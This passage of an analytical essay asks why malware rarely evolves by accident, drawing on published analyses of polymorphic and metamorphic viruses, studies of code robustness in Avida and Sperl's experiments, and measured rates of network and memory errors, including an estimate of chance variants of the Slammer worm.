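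He also thought the word "mutation" was misleading. The engines only simulated it, and every copy had the same body under the encryption. Antivirus companies exploited this with scanners that ran a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, waited for the virus to decrypt itself, and then searched its body for familiar bytes.

### Strong selection with no response

Plant and animal breeders use a simple equation to predict how a population will change when only some of its members reproduce:

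response = heritability × selection

Selection is the difference between the average of the parents and the average of their whole generation. Response is the difference between the average of their offspring and the average of the parents' whole generation. Heritability is the fraction of the parents' advantage that the offspring keep. If a farmer sows seed only from wheat plants that are 10 centimetres taller than average, and the next crop is on average 3 centimetres taller than the last, heritability is 3/10, or 0.3.

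We can score a copy of a virus 1 if the scanner misses it and 0 if the scanner finds it. Suppose the scanner misses 10% of the copies of a polymorphic virus and users delete the rest. That figure is realistic for a bad scanner. Ször and Ferrie recall in *Hunting For Metamorphic* that when Bontchev tested products against MtE viruses, most missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%.

Out of 1,000 copies, 100 survive the scan. If each survivor scores 1 and each detected copy scores 0, the average score is 0.1 before the scan and 1 among the survivors, so selection is 0.9, which is extremely strong. But the engine generates each new decryption routine independently of the parent's, so heritability is zero and the response to selection is 0 × 0.9 = 0. If each survivor makes ten copies, the scanner will miss about 100 of the new 1,000, and it would still miss about 10% after fifty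 generations.

If half of the offspring kept their parent's routine and the other half drew a new one, heritability would be 0.5 and the response 0.45, so the scanner would miss 55% of the next generation. Heritability was closer to 1 in the corrupted CIH virus, because its copies inherited the bytes that scanners failed to recognise. It was zero for the "immortal" copies of the Morris worm, as it was for the polymorphic virus.

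Selection without inheritance can look like growing resistance. Ször and Ferrie point out that if a user keeps replacing infected files from backups, a 10% miss rate can eventually build up to 100% on that machine. Suppose all 100 programs on a computer are infected. The scanner finds 90, and the user restores them. The virus infects those 90 again, and the scanner misses 9 of the new infections, which makes 19 in total. After 22 rounds there are about 90 infected files that the scanner cannot detect, and after 44 rounds about 99. These files accumulate because nobody removes them, but they do not pass on their ability to evade the scanner. If one of them reached another machine with the same scanner, the scanner would find about 90% of the copies it made there.

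The variety was useful to the virus, since a scanner that could recognize an unchanging virus could find every copy of it. Viruses with an engine may well have outlasted similar ones without it, and copies inherited the engine as part of the body, but a programmer had put it there. An accidental error in the body could also pass from copy to copy, as in any other virus, whereas a copy would not pass on damage to its decryption routine. Polymorphism therefore added a huge amount of variation that selection could not act on, and left heritable variation about as rare as it had been.

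### When the whole body changes

A metamorphic virus rewrites all of its code in each copy, so it has no constant body for scanners to find. Regswap, from December 1998, kept the same instructions but changed which registers (small storage slots inside a processor) they used. Ghost, discovered in May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines, which can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Scanners could still find both viruses with search patterns, because the pieces hardly changed.

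Zmist was much more ambitious. It took a program apart, moved the program's instructions aside, placed its own among them, corrected the addresses that had shifted, and put everything back together. It also replaced some of its own instructions with equivalents. Ször and Ferrie saw no crashes in their test infections, which apparently surprised even the virus's author.

Simile, from 2002, translated its code into an intermediate form, removed the padding that earlier generations had added, rearranged the code, added new padding, and translated the result back. The removal step stopped the virus from growing without limit. Without it, a 32-kilobyte virus that grew 20% each generation would exceed a megabyte after 20 generations. *Striking Similarities* (Perriot, Ferrie and Ször, 2002) found that the engine that did this rewriting took up about 90% of the virus's roughly 14,000 lines of code.

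The heritability argument has to change for these viruses, because a new copy starts from its parent's current form. Ször and Ferrie describe byte sequences in Evol, another virus of 2000, that a scanner could use to recognise early generations but none after the third. Changes in appearance were therefore passing from one generation to the next and adding up. A scanner that missed one form might also miss many of its descendants, so selection could have produced a response. That response would have been hard to preserve, since the engine rewrote successful forms as readily as unsuccessful ones. It was probably small in Simile, which, according to Beaucamps, shrank to roughly the same form in every generation.

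A metamorphic virus changes its code but not its behaviour, because its rewriting rules replace code only with other code that has the same effect. Iliopoulos and colleagues wrote in 2008 that each new instance kept "the exact same core functionality as its ancestor". Copies inherited their behaviour almost perfectly, but they all behaved alike, so selection had nothing better to favour. In the breeder's equation, heritability is high and selection is zero, the opposite of the problem with polymorphic decryption routines.

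The exception is a bug in the engine. If Simile mistranslated one of its own instructions and the result still worked, later copies would inherit the mistake, because they would be translating the altered code. A virus copied byte for byte lacks this source of undirected change. Perriot and colleagues found that Simile sometimes produced garbage or ruined files by accident, but they do not report an accidental variant that went on spreading. They also wrote that even people struggled to tell whether a specimen was a known variant or a new one, so a working mistake could have escaped notice. They attribute only one variant, Simile.C, to a different author, who changed the messages without understanding the code. Its main message rarely appeared correctly.

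Bistro, a virus of October 2000, could also pass changes to other programs. It sometimes used equivalent instructions to rewrite 480 bytes where its host program began. If the host was a worm without an engine of its own, the worm's later copies would keep the new bytes, and a scanner might no longer recognise them. Removing Bistro would not necessarily restore the original worm. Bistro's designed engine could therefore produce heritable variation in a worm whose author had not planned any. Ször and Ferrie presented this mostly as a future danger and did not describe a worm that had changed in this way and spread.

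### Disguises that copies could inherit

Some polymorphic viruses changed their decryption routines slowly. *Evolving Polymorphism*, a text from the virus-writing scene, explains that the changes depended on factors such as the day of the year, the date stored in the computer's built-in software, or the parent's generation number. An antivirus researcher who made test copies on one machine in one afternoon would see only a few of the possible forms.

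Parents and offspring often looked alike in these viruses, but mostly because the same conditions had produced both. Geneticists who compare relatives sharing a home likewise have to separate the effects of inheritance from those of a shared environment. Suppose that a scanner misses the routines a virus writes on Mondays. Copies made on Monday survive, but the copies they make on Tuesday have Tuesday's routines, like all other copies made that day. The generation number does pass from parent to offspring, but it goes up by one each time. If the scanner misses only the seventh generation, it still finds the survivors' offspring, which belong to the eighth.

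Mark Ludwig, a physicist by training who published books on virus writing, made a virus's disguise heritable. Dibbell (1995) describes Ludwig's "Darwinian Genetic Mutation Engine", which appeared in a book in 1993, in *Viruses Are Good for You*. The engine gave a polymorphic virus a "genetic memory", so that a copy that escaped a scanner could pass on the features that had helped it escape. Two viruses that met could optionally exchange some of these features. In the earlier example, a heritability of 0.8 would raise the share of copies that the scanner missed from 10% to 82% in one generation. Dibbell gives no figures for Ludwig's engine but reports that its viruses easily beat existing scanners in Ludwig's experiments.

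This was evolution by any ordinary definition, and nobody chose the winning forms in advance. These viruses still don't count as wild-evolved malware, because their successes came in experiments and the engine varied only the disguise. It could adapt a virus to a new scanner but not give it a new way to enter a computer.

According to Dibbell, Ludwig's experiments persuaded him that Darwinian mechanisms alone could not have produced life as we know it. Ludwig considered viruses a fairer test of evolution than systems like Ray's Tierra, because nobody had designed DOS, the operating system of early PCs, to support digital life. But his engine is poor evidence for his conclusion. It could only produce forms that he had made possible, so it would have run out of new ones however powerful natural selection is in nature. He had also written the machinery of inheritance himself, so the test lost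 much of the neutrality that he valued in DOS.

According to the biologist Gert Korthof's *Reactive or creative evolution?*, Ludwig accepted "reactive" evolution, in which organisms respond to pressure from their surroundings, but not "creative" evolution, because he thought selection was supplying the information from outside. Korthof objected that natural selection normally works this way. A bird's wing, for example, reflects the properties of air because air affected which birds survived. Ludwig's response, *Mark Ludwig* (2006), maintained that he had shown that sufficiently complex computer life could evolve and that evolution could be very efficient at solving problems of survival. He seems to have been right in the case of hiding from a scanner.

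### Simile's weights and Zellome's equations

Simile had some inheritance of this kind in addition to its rewriting engine. Beaucamps counts 24 choices that the virus made with adjustable probabilities, such as whether to encrypt its body and where to put its code in a file. Whenever it chose an option, it became slightly more likely to choose the same option again, and its copies inherited the adjusted probabilities. Upper and lower limits on the probabilities kept every option possible.

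Selection could act on these weights. If scanners were good at finding encrypted copies, most survivors would come from lineages that had seldom used encryption, and they would pass on that tendency. Beaucamps says that a strong tendency shows which choices most of a copy's ancestors made and survived. But the weights would also become lopsided without any scanners, because a lineage that happened to choose encryption a few times would become more likely to choose it again. A strong tendency in a single specimen is therefore not evidence of selection. Better evidence would be many separate lineages that started with even odds and mostly ended up with the same tendency.

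In *Flibi night*, an analysis of a later virus that deliberately introduced random errors into its own code, Ferrie (2011) accepted Simile's scheme as a kind of evolution but said it could not produce new behaviours. This is correct if a new behaviour means something that Simile's author had not programmed. However, one of the weights affected what share of suitable files the virus infected, initially about half. Selection could in principle have made Simile spread more or less aggressively, changing its behaviour and not only its appearance. Selection had little opportunity to do this, since Perriot and colleagues knew of only a minor outbreak, at some large companies in Spain.

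The worm Zellome used much more elaborate selection and got less from it. Ferrie and Heather Shannon analysed it in Virus Bulletin in May 2005. Zellome encrypted its code with a randomly chosen quadratic function, and then, instead of working out the inverse, it used a genetic algorithm to search for one:

1. It generated 16,384 random arithmetic expressions.
2. It scored each expression by how close its output came to the correct decrypted values.
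3. It made a new set of the same size. Of these, 15% were unchanged expressions, 50% were altered ones, and 35% combined parts of two parents. To choose an expression to keep, alter or combine, it drew four at random and took the best.
4. It repeated the scoring and replacement until an expression decrypted all 256 possible values correctly.

This usually took 50 to 150 rounds, or roughly 0.8 to 2.5 million expressions, and from five minutes to half a day. Selection was clearly working. Every successful expression that Ferrie and Shannon saw contained a square root, as expected in the inverse of a quadratic, while only a quarter contained a sine.

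But the engine evolved expressions inside one computer, not the worm itself. An expression did well if it decrypted the code, whether or not a scanner would recognise the finished worm. (Later laboratory researchers did use detection as the test.) Each time the engine ran, it chose a new quadratic function and started a new search, so a successful search in one worm gave its offspring no advantage. Ferrie and Shannon found the results no harder to detect than ordinary polymorphic code. The first two variants also lacked a file they needed to compile the new worm, so on most machines the search was probably wasted.

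### What a count of samples measures

Bitdefender's estimate of 65 million malware samples is not good evidence that a great deal of evolution took place, because security companies often count distinct files, and one virus can produce a very large number of those. A collection with a copy of Ghost in each of its possible orders would contain over 3.6 million different files but only one virus. Even a virus that never changes produces a different file for every program it infects, because the host programs differ. People also add to the total with toolkits. *Advanced Code Evolution Techniques and Computer Virus Generator Kits*, a chapter by Ször, points out that these toolkits use similar techniques to make variants that look different.

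A count of evolved forms would have to leave out the differences that engines and toolkits are designed to produce. Antivirus researchers do something similar when they normalise code, converting it to a standard form before comparing it. Szappanos (2002), in *Are There Any Polymorphic Macro Viruses at All?*, describes the aim for macro viruses as getting identical code from all replicas of the same virus. Any remaining differences would be worth checking for accidents, though they would also include programmers' edits. Szappanos warns that normalising can discard important information. It might remove a harmless accident, such as the blank lines that built up in Gambler, along with the deliberate disguise.

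## How much random change a program can survive

The blank lines that built up in the macro virus Gambler did not affect how it ran. Where such harmless changes are rare, nearly every copying error ends a line of descent. Mutational robustness is the share of random changes that leave a program working, or R = N/M, where M is the number of possible changes and N is the number that are not lethal.

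The medium reading depends on R being close to zero for machine code. Published estimates of R range from a fraction of a percent to about 40%, largely because researchers made different kinds of changes and used different tests of survival.

### How one flipped bit can break a program

Most PCs run x86 machine code, in which instructions vary in length and nothing marks where one ends. The processor determines each instruction's length as it reads it, then treats the next byte as the start of the next instruction.

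In 32-bit code, for example, the five bytes B8 01 00 00 00 (in hexadecimal) put the number 1 into a register called EAX. If an error flips one bit and turns B8 into B0, the processor reads a two-byte instruction that changes only the lowest byte of EAX. It then reads the next two bytes, 00 00, as an instruction to add a number to the value stored at the memory address in EAX. That address is probably invalid, in which case Windows stops the program. If the program survives, the last 00 combines with the start of the following instruction to form another unintended instruction.

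Other errors have no effect, such as a flipped bit in an executable file's padding. These are filler bytes that round a section up to a standard size. An error in code that rarely runs may not matter for a long time, as with the damaged payload of the virus Frodo. Robustness therefore depends on the program as well as the language.

### What Tierra and Avida changed

Early evidence that machine-like code could not evolve came from redcode, the language of Core War, a game in which programs try to disable one another. Steen Rasmussen made redcode's copying instruction occasionally make mistakes, and the self-copying programs died out. Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002), in *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*, later ran a version of redcode on Avida, a research platform for evolving programs. More than 99.7% of changes to code that ran were harmful. In 100 trials of at least 2,000 generations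 each, no beneficial change appeared after the first 70 generations.

Ray blamed the numbers inside redcode's instructions. If an error changes the operation but not the address it works on, or the reverse, the resulting instruction is unlikely to make sense. Instructions in Tierra contained no numbers, so a program had to build any number it needed. Starting from 0, it could flip the lowest bit to get 1, shift left twice to get 4, and flip the lowest bit again to get 5.

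A jump instruction in Tierra searched for a matching pattern in the code. If there was none, Tierra set an error flag and ignored the jump, so the program kept running where an ordinary program might have crashed.

Avida went further in separating instructions from their arguments. Its "inc" instruction adds 1 to a register called BX by default, but if a marker called nop-A follows, it adds 1 to AX instead. An error that destroys the marker still leaves a valid instruction.

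Ofria and colleagues compared five versions of Avida's language. They took the most common program from each run, made every possible one-instruction change, and tested each mutant alone. A 100-instruction program in a language with 28 instructions has 2,700 such mutants, because each instruction can change into 27 others. The version without marker patterns adapted poorly, partly because its programs could hardly change their length.

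Most of these populations descended from a hand-written program with a robustness of only 0.005, not much better than redcode's figure of under 0.003. Its descendants still evolved and became far more robust, so a low starting value was not enough to prevent evolution. The program's ability to become more tolerant of random change, for example by growing, seems to have mattered more.

Once a language allowed evolution, many details of its design made little difference. Bryson and Ofria (2013), in *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, ran 200 populations of each design in each of seven environments. Two changes, more flexible arguments and separate input and output instructions, helped in most environments, but most other changes had no systematic effect. All of these designs were variants of Avida, so we can't infer from this result how x86 would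 do.

### The source of the lowest estimate

Iliopoulos and colleagues claim that x86 tolerates changes to only fractions of a percent of the code, citing a paper by Ofria and colleagues. But the matching figure in that paper is for redcode. Although the two languages share some weaknesses, such as numbers inside instructions, the x86 estimate is based on analogy rather than measurement.

Iliopoulos and colleagues also cite the paper to support their view that 10–40% of changes should ideally be neutral. Avida's ancestor started at 0.5%, so evolution can begin below that range. The higher level may instead be largely a result of evolution. Ofria and colleagues found that average robustness stayed constant while the programs kept improving, and suggested that the populations had adapted to a "comfortable" level.

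### Programs that mutated on Windows

Thomas Sperl tried to make programs evolve on an ordinary PC, without a simulated computer. *Taking the redpill* (Sperl, 2010) describes programs stored in a meta-language. When a program started, a small translator turned each stored byte into a block of x86 code. There were 256 possible bytes but only 49 instructions, so several bytes could stand for the same instruction, as several DNA codons stand for one amino acid. The blocks all had the same length, so a wrong byte did not change where the next instruction began.

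Each program copied itself into its own folder under a random name and then ran the copy. It could make five copies, and it flipped random bits in them. Depending on the rate of flipping, between 68% and 90% of the copies had at least one flipped bit.

Sperl ran the experiment on Windows XP with several guard programs, which closed error messages, stopped endless loops and killed old processes. If more than 350 processes were running, one guard killed three-quarters of them. Nachenberg had argued that a crash caused by a real virus would lead the user to clean the machine, but because of the guards, a crash in this experiment ended only the program that crashed.

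#### The population that stopped mutating

About a hundred generations into the first long run, Sperl found that all the files were identical. A mutation in one program had altered the translation of the instruction that flipped the bits, so its descendants copied themselves exactly. Their offspring all worked, while the other programs kept producing broken ones.

As a rough illustration, if 83% of a mutating program's offspring carry a change (the average of Sperl's five rates) and half of those changed offspring fail, the program leaves about 2.9 working offspring out of five, compared with five for an exact copier. The descendants of one exact copier among 350 programs would then be a majority of the population after about a dozen generations.

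This was evolution by undirected change and selection on a real operating system, although Sperl had built the mechanism that produced the changes, and the new trait was the loss of that mechanism. The result also complicates the medium reading, which relies on exact copying. If most changes are harmful, selection favours exact copying, so even malware that began with a high error rate might evolve a lower one.

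Sperl added another guard that looked for clones and deleted them. It checked each running file with a probability of 1/59, so a group of 42 clones had about a 51% chance of being discovered in each round. This is a little like an antivirus company noticing a program once it becomes common.

The next run lasted an estimated 400 to 600 generations. The 100 programs sampled differed from the ancestor by an average of 192 mutations, 153 of which they all shared. The simplest explanation is that all 100 descended from one program that already had most or all of the 153, so changes had clearly accumulated.

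But Sperl analysed only two of the mutations in detail, and both seemed neutral. One had no effect on behaviour, and the other let the random file names include three punctuation marks as well as the letters a to z. Sperl acknowledged that selection was weak in this experiment, and there is no sign of a new ability.

#### Checking Sperl's robustness figures

Sperl compared the meta-language with an earlier program, Gloeobacter violaceus, which mutated its x86 code directly. After several hundred generations of each, Sperl collected 2,500 files and counted the mutations that occurred in more than 50 of them. Mutations in padding do no harm, so their density shows how dense mutations in working code would be if none were lethal. Dividing the density in working code by the density in padding gives an estimate of robustness.

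For the x86 program, there were 10 mutations in 683 bytes of code and 284 in 2,229 bytes of padding:

(10/683) ÷ (284/2,229) = 0.015 ÷ 0.127 ≈ 0.115

For the meta-language, Sperl divided 0.039 by 0.092 and got 0.424. But the paper gives the padding density as 151/2,427, which is 0.062. With that figure, the calculation is:

(81/2,084) ÷ (151/2,427) = 0.039 ÷ 0.062 ≈ 0.625

The lower density is probably correct. A density of 0.092 would require about 223 mutations in the padding, which would bring the total across all regions above the 291 that Sperl counted in the whole file. The misprint could instead be in the size of the padding. With 0.625, the meta-language is about 5.4 times as robust as x86, not about four times as Sperl concluded.

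The x86 figure is too uncertain to justify three decimal places. If the 10 mutations were independent, sampling error alone means the true value could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.21. Even the low end of that range is far above a fraction of a percent. The measure is also fairly strict, because a slightly harmful mutation would probably have disappeared over hundreds of generations.

Sperl (2011), in *Imitation of Life*, provides data for a rough independent check. A program of 20,480 bytes that made three offspring could sustain its population only up to an average of roughly 1.9 to 2.3 flipped bits per copy. At that limit, about one offspring in three must survive. If each flip is independently harmless with probability s, and m is the average number of flips, then:

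e^(−m(1 − s)) = 1/3

This puts s between 0.41 and 0.52. The estimate covers the whole file, including any padding, and assumes that mutations were the only cause of death, so it cannot show whether 0.424 or 0.625 is correct. But it supports the claim that Sperl's programs tolerated a large share of random changes.

### Ordinary software

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues tested 22 programs that nobody had designed to evolve. They copied, deleted or swapped instructions at random, either in the source code or in the assembly code, a readable form of machine code. On average, 36.8% of the changes were neutral, meaning that the program still passed all its tests. The average for changes to assembly code was 39.6%, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

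Weak tests could inflate these numbers. *Software Entropy* (2026) treats many surviving variants near a program as a sign that its tests are too permissive. The result for an audio encoder ranged from 22.1% with one set of tests to 72.3% with another. To address this problem, Schulte and colleagues included four small sorting programs whose tests exercised every instruction. Between 21% and 26% of changes to the programs' assembly code were neutral. The researchers also checked 35 neutral variants of one sorting program by hand, and all of them sorted correctly.

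When the only test was whether a modified sorting program compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8% of modified versions passed. Only about a quarter of changes left the program sorting correctly, so roughly four out of five harmful changes made it give wrong results without crashing. This bears on Nachenberg's argument about crashes because, if viruses behave similarly, a damaged copy may often fail without crashing and so not lead the user to the healthy copies.

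Schulte and colleagues also built up random changes in a sorting program of 175 lines of assembly code. In each round they made random changes and kept 100 variants that passed the tests, and they continued until each variant was 250 neutral steps from the original. Robustness rose along the way, but only slightly when they did not let the programs grow. Ordinary code can therefore change a great deal through small steps that each leave it working.

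However, these changes were less disruptive than copying errors in malware. Each one moved or removed a complete, valid instruction, and the assembler then recalculated the jump distances. A flipped bit in a finished program can create an invalid instruction or make the processor misread the instructions that follow, and nothing corrects the addresses. The 21–26% for well-tested programs is probably too high an estimate for random corruption of an x86 virus, particularly a small one with few spare bytes.

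| Source | Code | Change | Test of survival | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iliopoulos and colleagues | x86 | Not specified | Not specified | Fractions of a percent |
| Ofria and colleagues | Redcode | Random mutation of code that runs | No harm to replication | Under 0.3% |
| Ofria and colleagues | Avida's ancestor | One instruction replaced | Copies itself at least as well | 0.5% |
| Sperl | x86 | Mainly single-byte or bit changes | Persists over generations, compared with padding | 11.5% |
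| Sperl | Meta-language | Bit flips | Persists over generations, compared with padding | 42.4% as published, 62.5% recomputed |
| Schulte and colleagues | Assembly code of ordinary programs | Instruction copied, deleted or swapped | Passes the program's tests | 39.6% on average |

Sperl's estimate is the best of these for malware in x86 code, because it comes from random errors in a program that had to keep copying itself. It falls just inside the range that Iliopoulos and colleagues considered ideal. But it is based on one program and only ten mutations, and the figure could easily be much lower for a tightly written virus.

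### Flibi

The virus W32/Flibi used this approach outside the experiment. Sperl wrote that Ferrie had analysed the 2010 program, and the virus in Ferrie's first report has the same translator, eight-byte blocks and random file names. Flibi also copied itself to other drives and set Windows to start it automatically.

Each time Flibi copied itself, it changed the new file in three ways:

- Each byte had a 0.02% chance that one of its bits would flip.
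- There was a 0.003% chance of exchanging two neighbouring four-byte groups.
- There was a 20% chance, each time the virus ran, that it would delete between 1 and 32 bytes, moving earlier bytes into the gap and filling their old place with instructions that did nothing.

Ferrie does not give the file's size. If it was 6,144 bytes, as in Sperl's experiment, copies had an average of about 1.2 flipped bits, and 71% of copies had at least one.

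Ferrie found that these changes often broke the virus, because they could damage the file header, which Windows needs to load the program. He also expected the deletions to simplify the virus, as losing macros had simplified the macro viruses, until it did only the minimum, such as copying itself to one folder and running again only when a user opened it.

Ferrie concluded that Flibi's "biggest challenge is simply to survive", and that good generic detection could kill it before it changed beyond recognition. This seems reasonable, since a scanner that detects features shared by the early copies leaves few lines of descent in which anything new could arise. But he did not follow a population of the virus over time, so this was only a prediction.

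#### Attempts to make it more robust

In *Flibi* (May 2011), Ferrie showed how to replace some of the Flibi language's instructions with combinations of others, reducing the total to 18. With fewer instructions, more of the 256 byte values can share a meaning, so more errors should be harmless. But Sperl found that the longer combinations relied more on instructions that change memory or the order of execution. An error in one of these is more likely to crash the program, so a smaller language did not necessarily tolerate errors better.

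Ferrie's third *Flibi* article (November 2011) described a new version that had 32 instructions and could also copy a few bytes from other files into itself. The translator was still ordinary x86 code. It was small and had few alternative forms, so changes to it were often lethal. The new version scattered useless instructions through the translator, which Ferrie thought reduced the risk by spreading it over a wider area.

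Adding useless bytes to a program raises its measured robustness, because a larger share of errors is harmless. But it reduces the share of damaged copies only if the number of errors does not grow with the program's length, as when a virus makes one insertion per copy. If each byte instead has a 0.02% chance of an error, a program with 100 essential bytes will have an error in one of them in about 2% of copies, however many useless bytes surround them.

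Ferrie wrote that the new version was "more like a life form than ever before" but still had a weak point that defenders could attack. Neither he nor Sperl reports that any version of Flibi evolved a new way to spread.

### Replicators in the code of a real processor

Recent experiments suggest that a language does not have to be designed for evolution. *Computational Life* (2024) emulated the Z80, a processor common in early home computers. Its instructions, like those of x86, vary in length and can contain numbers. The researchers filled a grid with random programs, repeatedly joined two neighbours, and ran each pair for 256 steps. They also changed random bytes. Programs that copied themselves over their neighbours appeared without anyone writing them.

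Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, ran a similar experiment with 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each. The first successful replicators were long chains of instructions that copied two bytes at a time and filled the whole program. They were later replaced by replicators that used LDIR, a built-in instruction that copies a block of memory, and so needed only a few bytes for copying.

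The researchers then changed one, four or eight bytes in 100 replicators of each type. The LDIR replicators were the most likely to go on copying without errors, and the early chains were the least likely. When the researchers removed LDIR and its close relatives from the language, another kind of replicator emerged, which used a loop. It was more robust than the early chains but less robust than the LDIR replicators.

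Programs that solved mathematical tasks were more likely to get a chance to copy themselves, which sped up the change to compact replicators. But LDIR replicators also took over without the tasks, and Cicala and colleagues attribute this to the replicators' robustness. Selection could thus increase robustness, as in Avida.

The environment tolerated errors much better than Windows does. Memory addresses wrapped around within the 64 bytes of a pair, so every address was valid, and a faulty program ran until it used up its steps. Part of what people call the brittleness of machine code therefore comes from the operating system, which stops a program when it uses an address it should not.

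These replicators were also far simpler than a worm. They copied a few bytes into adjacent memory, while a worm has to open files or network connections through the operating system. A program that can copy itself may also be unable to improve. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) notes that hand-written Avida replicators can evolve, but that it is unclear how often randomly generated ones can.

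### Brittleness as a partial explanation

Brittleness slows evolution but does not stop it if errors are rare, because the undamaged copies keep replicating. Of 1,000 damaged copies, about 115 would still work at Sperl's estimate of 11.5%, but only about 3 at 0.3%. In a large outbreak, even the lowest estimate would allow some accidental variants, and a few did appear, such as the corrupted CIH virus.

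It is harder to explain the lack of new abilities this way, because macro viruses tolerated errors far better than machine-code viruses and still gained no major ability by accident. A program that survives random changes may also be unlikely to improve through them. WannaCry could survive damage to most of its code, but such damage was unlikely to produce a new way into a computer.

New abilities usually require new calls to the operating system, and random changes easily break these calls. Sperl estimated that if a program stores the address of a Windows function as a 32-bit number, a random change has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing the address of another function. Looking functions up by a short code raised the chance to about one in four. But the new function would still need suitable arguments, and the program would have to do something useful with the result.

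Brittleness therefore only partly explains the absence of wild-evolved malware. It is probably much of the reason that machine-code viruses rarely produced accidental variants while macro viruses produced hundreds. It does not explain why the more tolerant programs also failed to develop new abilities.

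## How often copying went wrong, and how many chances there were

A program that tolerates random changes will still produce no variants if every copy is exact. As in the earlier rough model, the number to expect is:

viable variants = copies made × chance of an undetected change × share of changed copies that still spread

Sperl's experiment gives a rough value for the last factor, 11.5% for one x86 program. The first two depend on how many copies a replicator makes and how well computers protect data from damage.

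### How checks keep copies exact

Computers send data over a network in packets, most of which carry a checksum. The sender treats the packet as a list of 16-bit numbers, adds them up and includes a value based on the total. The receiver repeats the sum and discards the packet if the result doesn't match. Suppose the numbers are 300, 20 and 5, which add up to 325. If the 20 arrives as 24, the total is 329 and the receiver discards the packet. But if the 5 also arrives as 1, the total is 325 again and the receiver accepts the damaged packet. A single flipped bit always changes the total, so an undetected error has to alter at least two of the numbers.

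Most links also add a stronger check, the CRC, which should miss only about one damaged packet in four billion. But it protects a packet only as far as the next machine. Jones (2015), in *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail*, explains that switches recalculate the CRC, so a switch that damages a packet internally can send it on with a valid one. This apparently happened at Twitter, where corrupt data passed both checks and ended up in a cache. (A bug in the operating system turned out to be partly responsible.)

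In *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree* (2000), Jonathan Stone and Craig Partridge found that between one packet in 1,100 and one in 32,000 arrived damaged and failed the TCP checksum, even on links where the CRC should have caught nearly every error. They estimated that the checksum missed an error in roughly one packet in 16 million to one in 10 billion.

An anecdote fits the higher rate. Levine, in *Re: The TCP and UDP checksum algorithm may soon need updating*, described a group that sent its data as 4-gigabyte files and found that about 20% arrived corrupted. Assuming each packet carried 1,460 bytes of data, that is about one undetected error per 12 million packets.

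Network checks can't detect damage that happened before the sender calculated the checksum, for example in the sender's memory. Error-correcting memory stores check bits with each word of data. Each check bit covers a different set of data bits, so the pattern of failed checks shows which bit is wrong. The usual design corrects one wrong bit per word and detects two.

Bautista-Gomez, Zyulkyarov and colleagues, in *Unprotected Computing*, scanned the memory of more than 900 small computers without error correction for about a year. After excluding one broken machine, they found over 55,000 errors in 12,135 terabyte-hours (one terabyte-hour is one terabyte of memory watched for one hour). Three machines produced nearly all of them, and the rest had fewer than 30 between them. Only 85 errors affected more than one bit in a word, and only nine affected more than two, so error correction would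 have dealt with almost all of them.

Most home computers had no error-correcting memory. *Cycles, Cells and Platters* (Nightingale, Douceur and Orgovan, 2011) studied crash reports from about 950,000 consumer PCs. Of those that ran for at least 30 days during the eight-month study, one in 1,700 crashed because a single bit had flipped in the roughly 30 megabytes of memory that held the core of Windows. At the same rate per byte, a virus occupying 3,000 bytes of memory (an assumed size) would suffer such an error on about one machine in 17 million. The true rate is probably higher, since the study missed flips that did not cause a crash.

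Among machines with repeated memory failures, at least 79% had the same bit flip at the same address more than once. A faulty machine may therefore keep producing the same variant, so there will be fewer different variants than errors.

Disks can also return wrong data without reporting an error. *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, by Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, covers 1.53 million disks over 41 months. The storage systems kept a checksum for every 4-kilobyte block and compared it with the data at each read. They also scanned whole groups of disks for damage about every two weeks and could usually repair it using the other disks. They found about 400,000 mismatches, all on 3,855 disks. An ordinary PC would probably have used the damaged blocks without detecting the error.

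Damage to stored data is often too extensive to produce a useful variant. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a 2007 study at the physics laboratory CERN found 500 errors and 128 megabytes of permanently corrupted data among 97 petabytes. If those errors account for all the damage, the average one covered about 256 kilobytes, enough to destroy a small virus completely. By contrast, Chess described corruption in macro viruses that sometimes affected only a few bytes.

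Processors also produce errors. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1 in 1,000 chips at Google had defects that could silently produce wrong results. In tests, the median rate for such chips was about one wrong output per 1,200 hours. If a processor corrupts a copy before calculating its checksum, the checksum will match the corrupted copy.

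### An estimate for Slammer

Slammer is a convenient case because the whole worm fitted into one packet. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a minimum of about 75,000 infected machines.

| Quantity | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful copies | 75,000 | 75,000 | Minimum count by Moore and colleagues, one infection per machine assumed |
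| Chance of an undetected change | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 16 million | Stone and Partridge's range, assumed to apply to Slammer |
| Share of changed copies that still spread | 11.5% | 11.5% | Assumed, from Sperl's x86 program |
| Expected viable variants | 0.0000009 | 0.0005 | Product of the three rows above |

Even the high estimate gives less than one chance in 1,800 that network errors produced a working variant during the outbreak. The assumption that 11.5% of altered copies would work is probably too high, since an undetected error has to change at least two places. If each change independently had an 11.5% chance of being harmless, about 1.3% of the altered copies would work.

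Almost none of the packets the worm sent reached a vulnerable machine, so counting them all would greatly overstate the chances for an altered copy to spread. At its peak, Slammer sent over 55 million packets a second. Assuming it kept this up for an hour, it sent about 200 billion, and at the higher error rate roughly 12,000 of these contained an undetected error. But the worm chose addresses at random, and only about one in 57,000 possible addresses belonged to one of the 75,000 vulnerable machines. On average, the altered packets would have reached 0.2 vulnerable machines, and nearly all the vulnerable machines already had the worm.

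Memory errors do not change the result much. The 75,000 copies together occupied about 28 megabytes. At the average error rate that Bautista-Gomez and colleagues measured, one error would occur in that memory about every eleven months, or about every 1,600 years at the rate for their healthy machines.

### Why Word produced so many more variants

Nobody measured how often Word corrupted a macro, but the 200 or so variants of NPAD give a minimum for the number of damaged copies. Assuming that half of the damaged copies could still spread, because about half of the code was payload, there were at least about 400. The high estimate for Slammer is 0.005 damaged copies, about 85,000 times fewer. The two programs differed much less in how well they survived damage. Under the same assumption, NPAD's damaged copies were about 4 times as likely to work as Slammer's if 11.5% of Slammer's altered copies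 worked, and about 40 times as likely if only 1.3% did.

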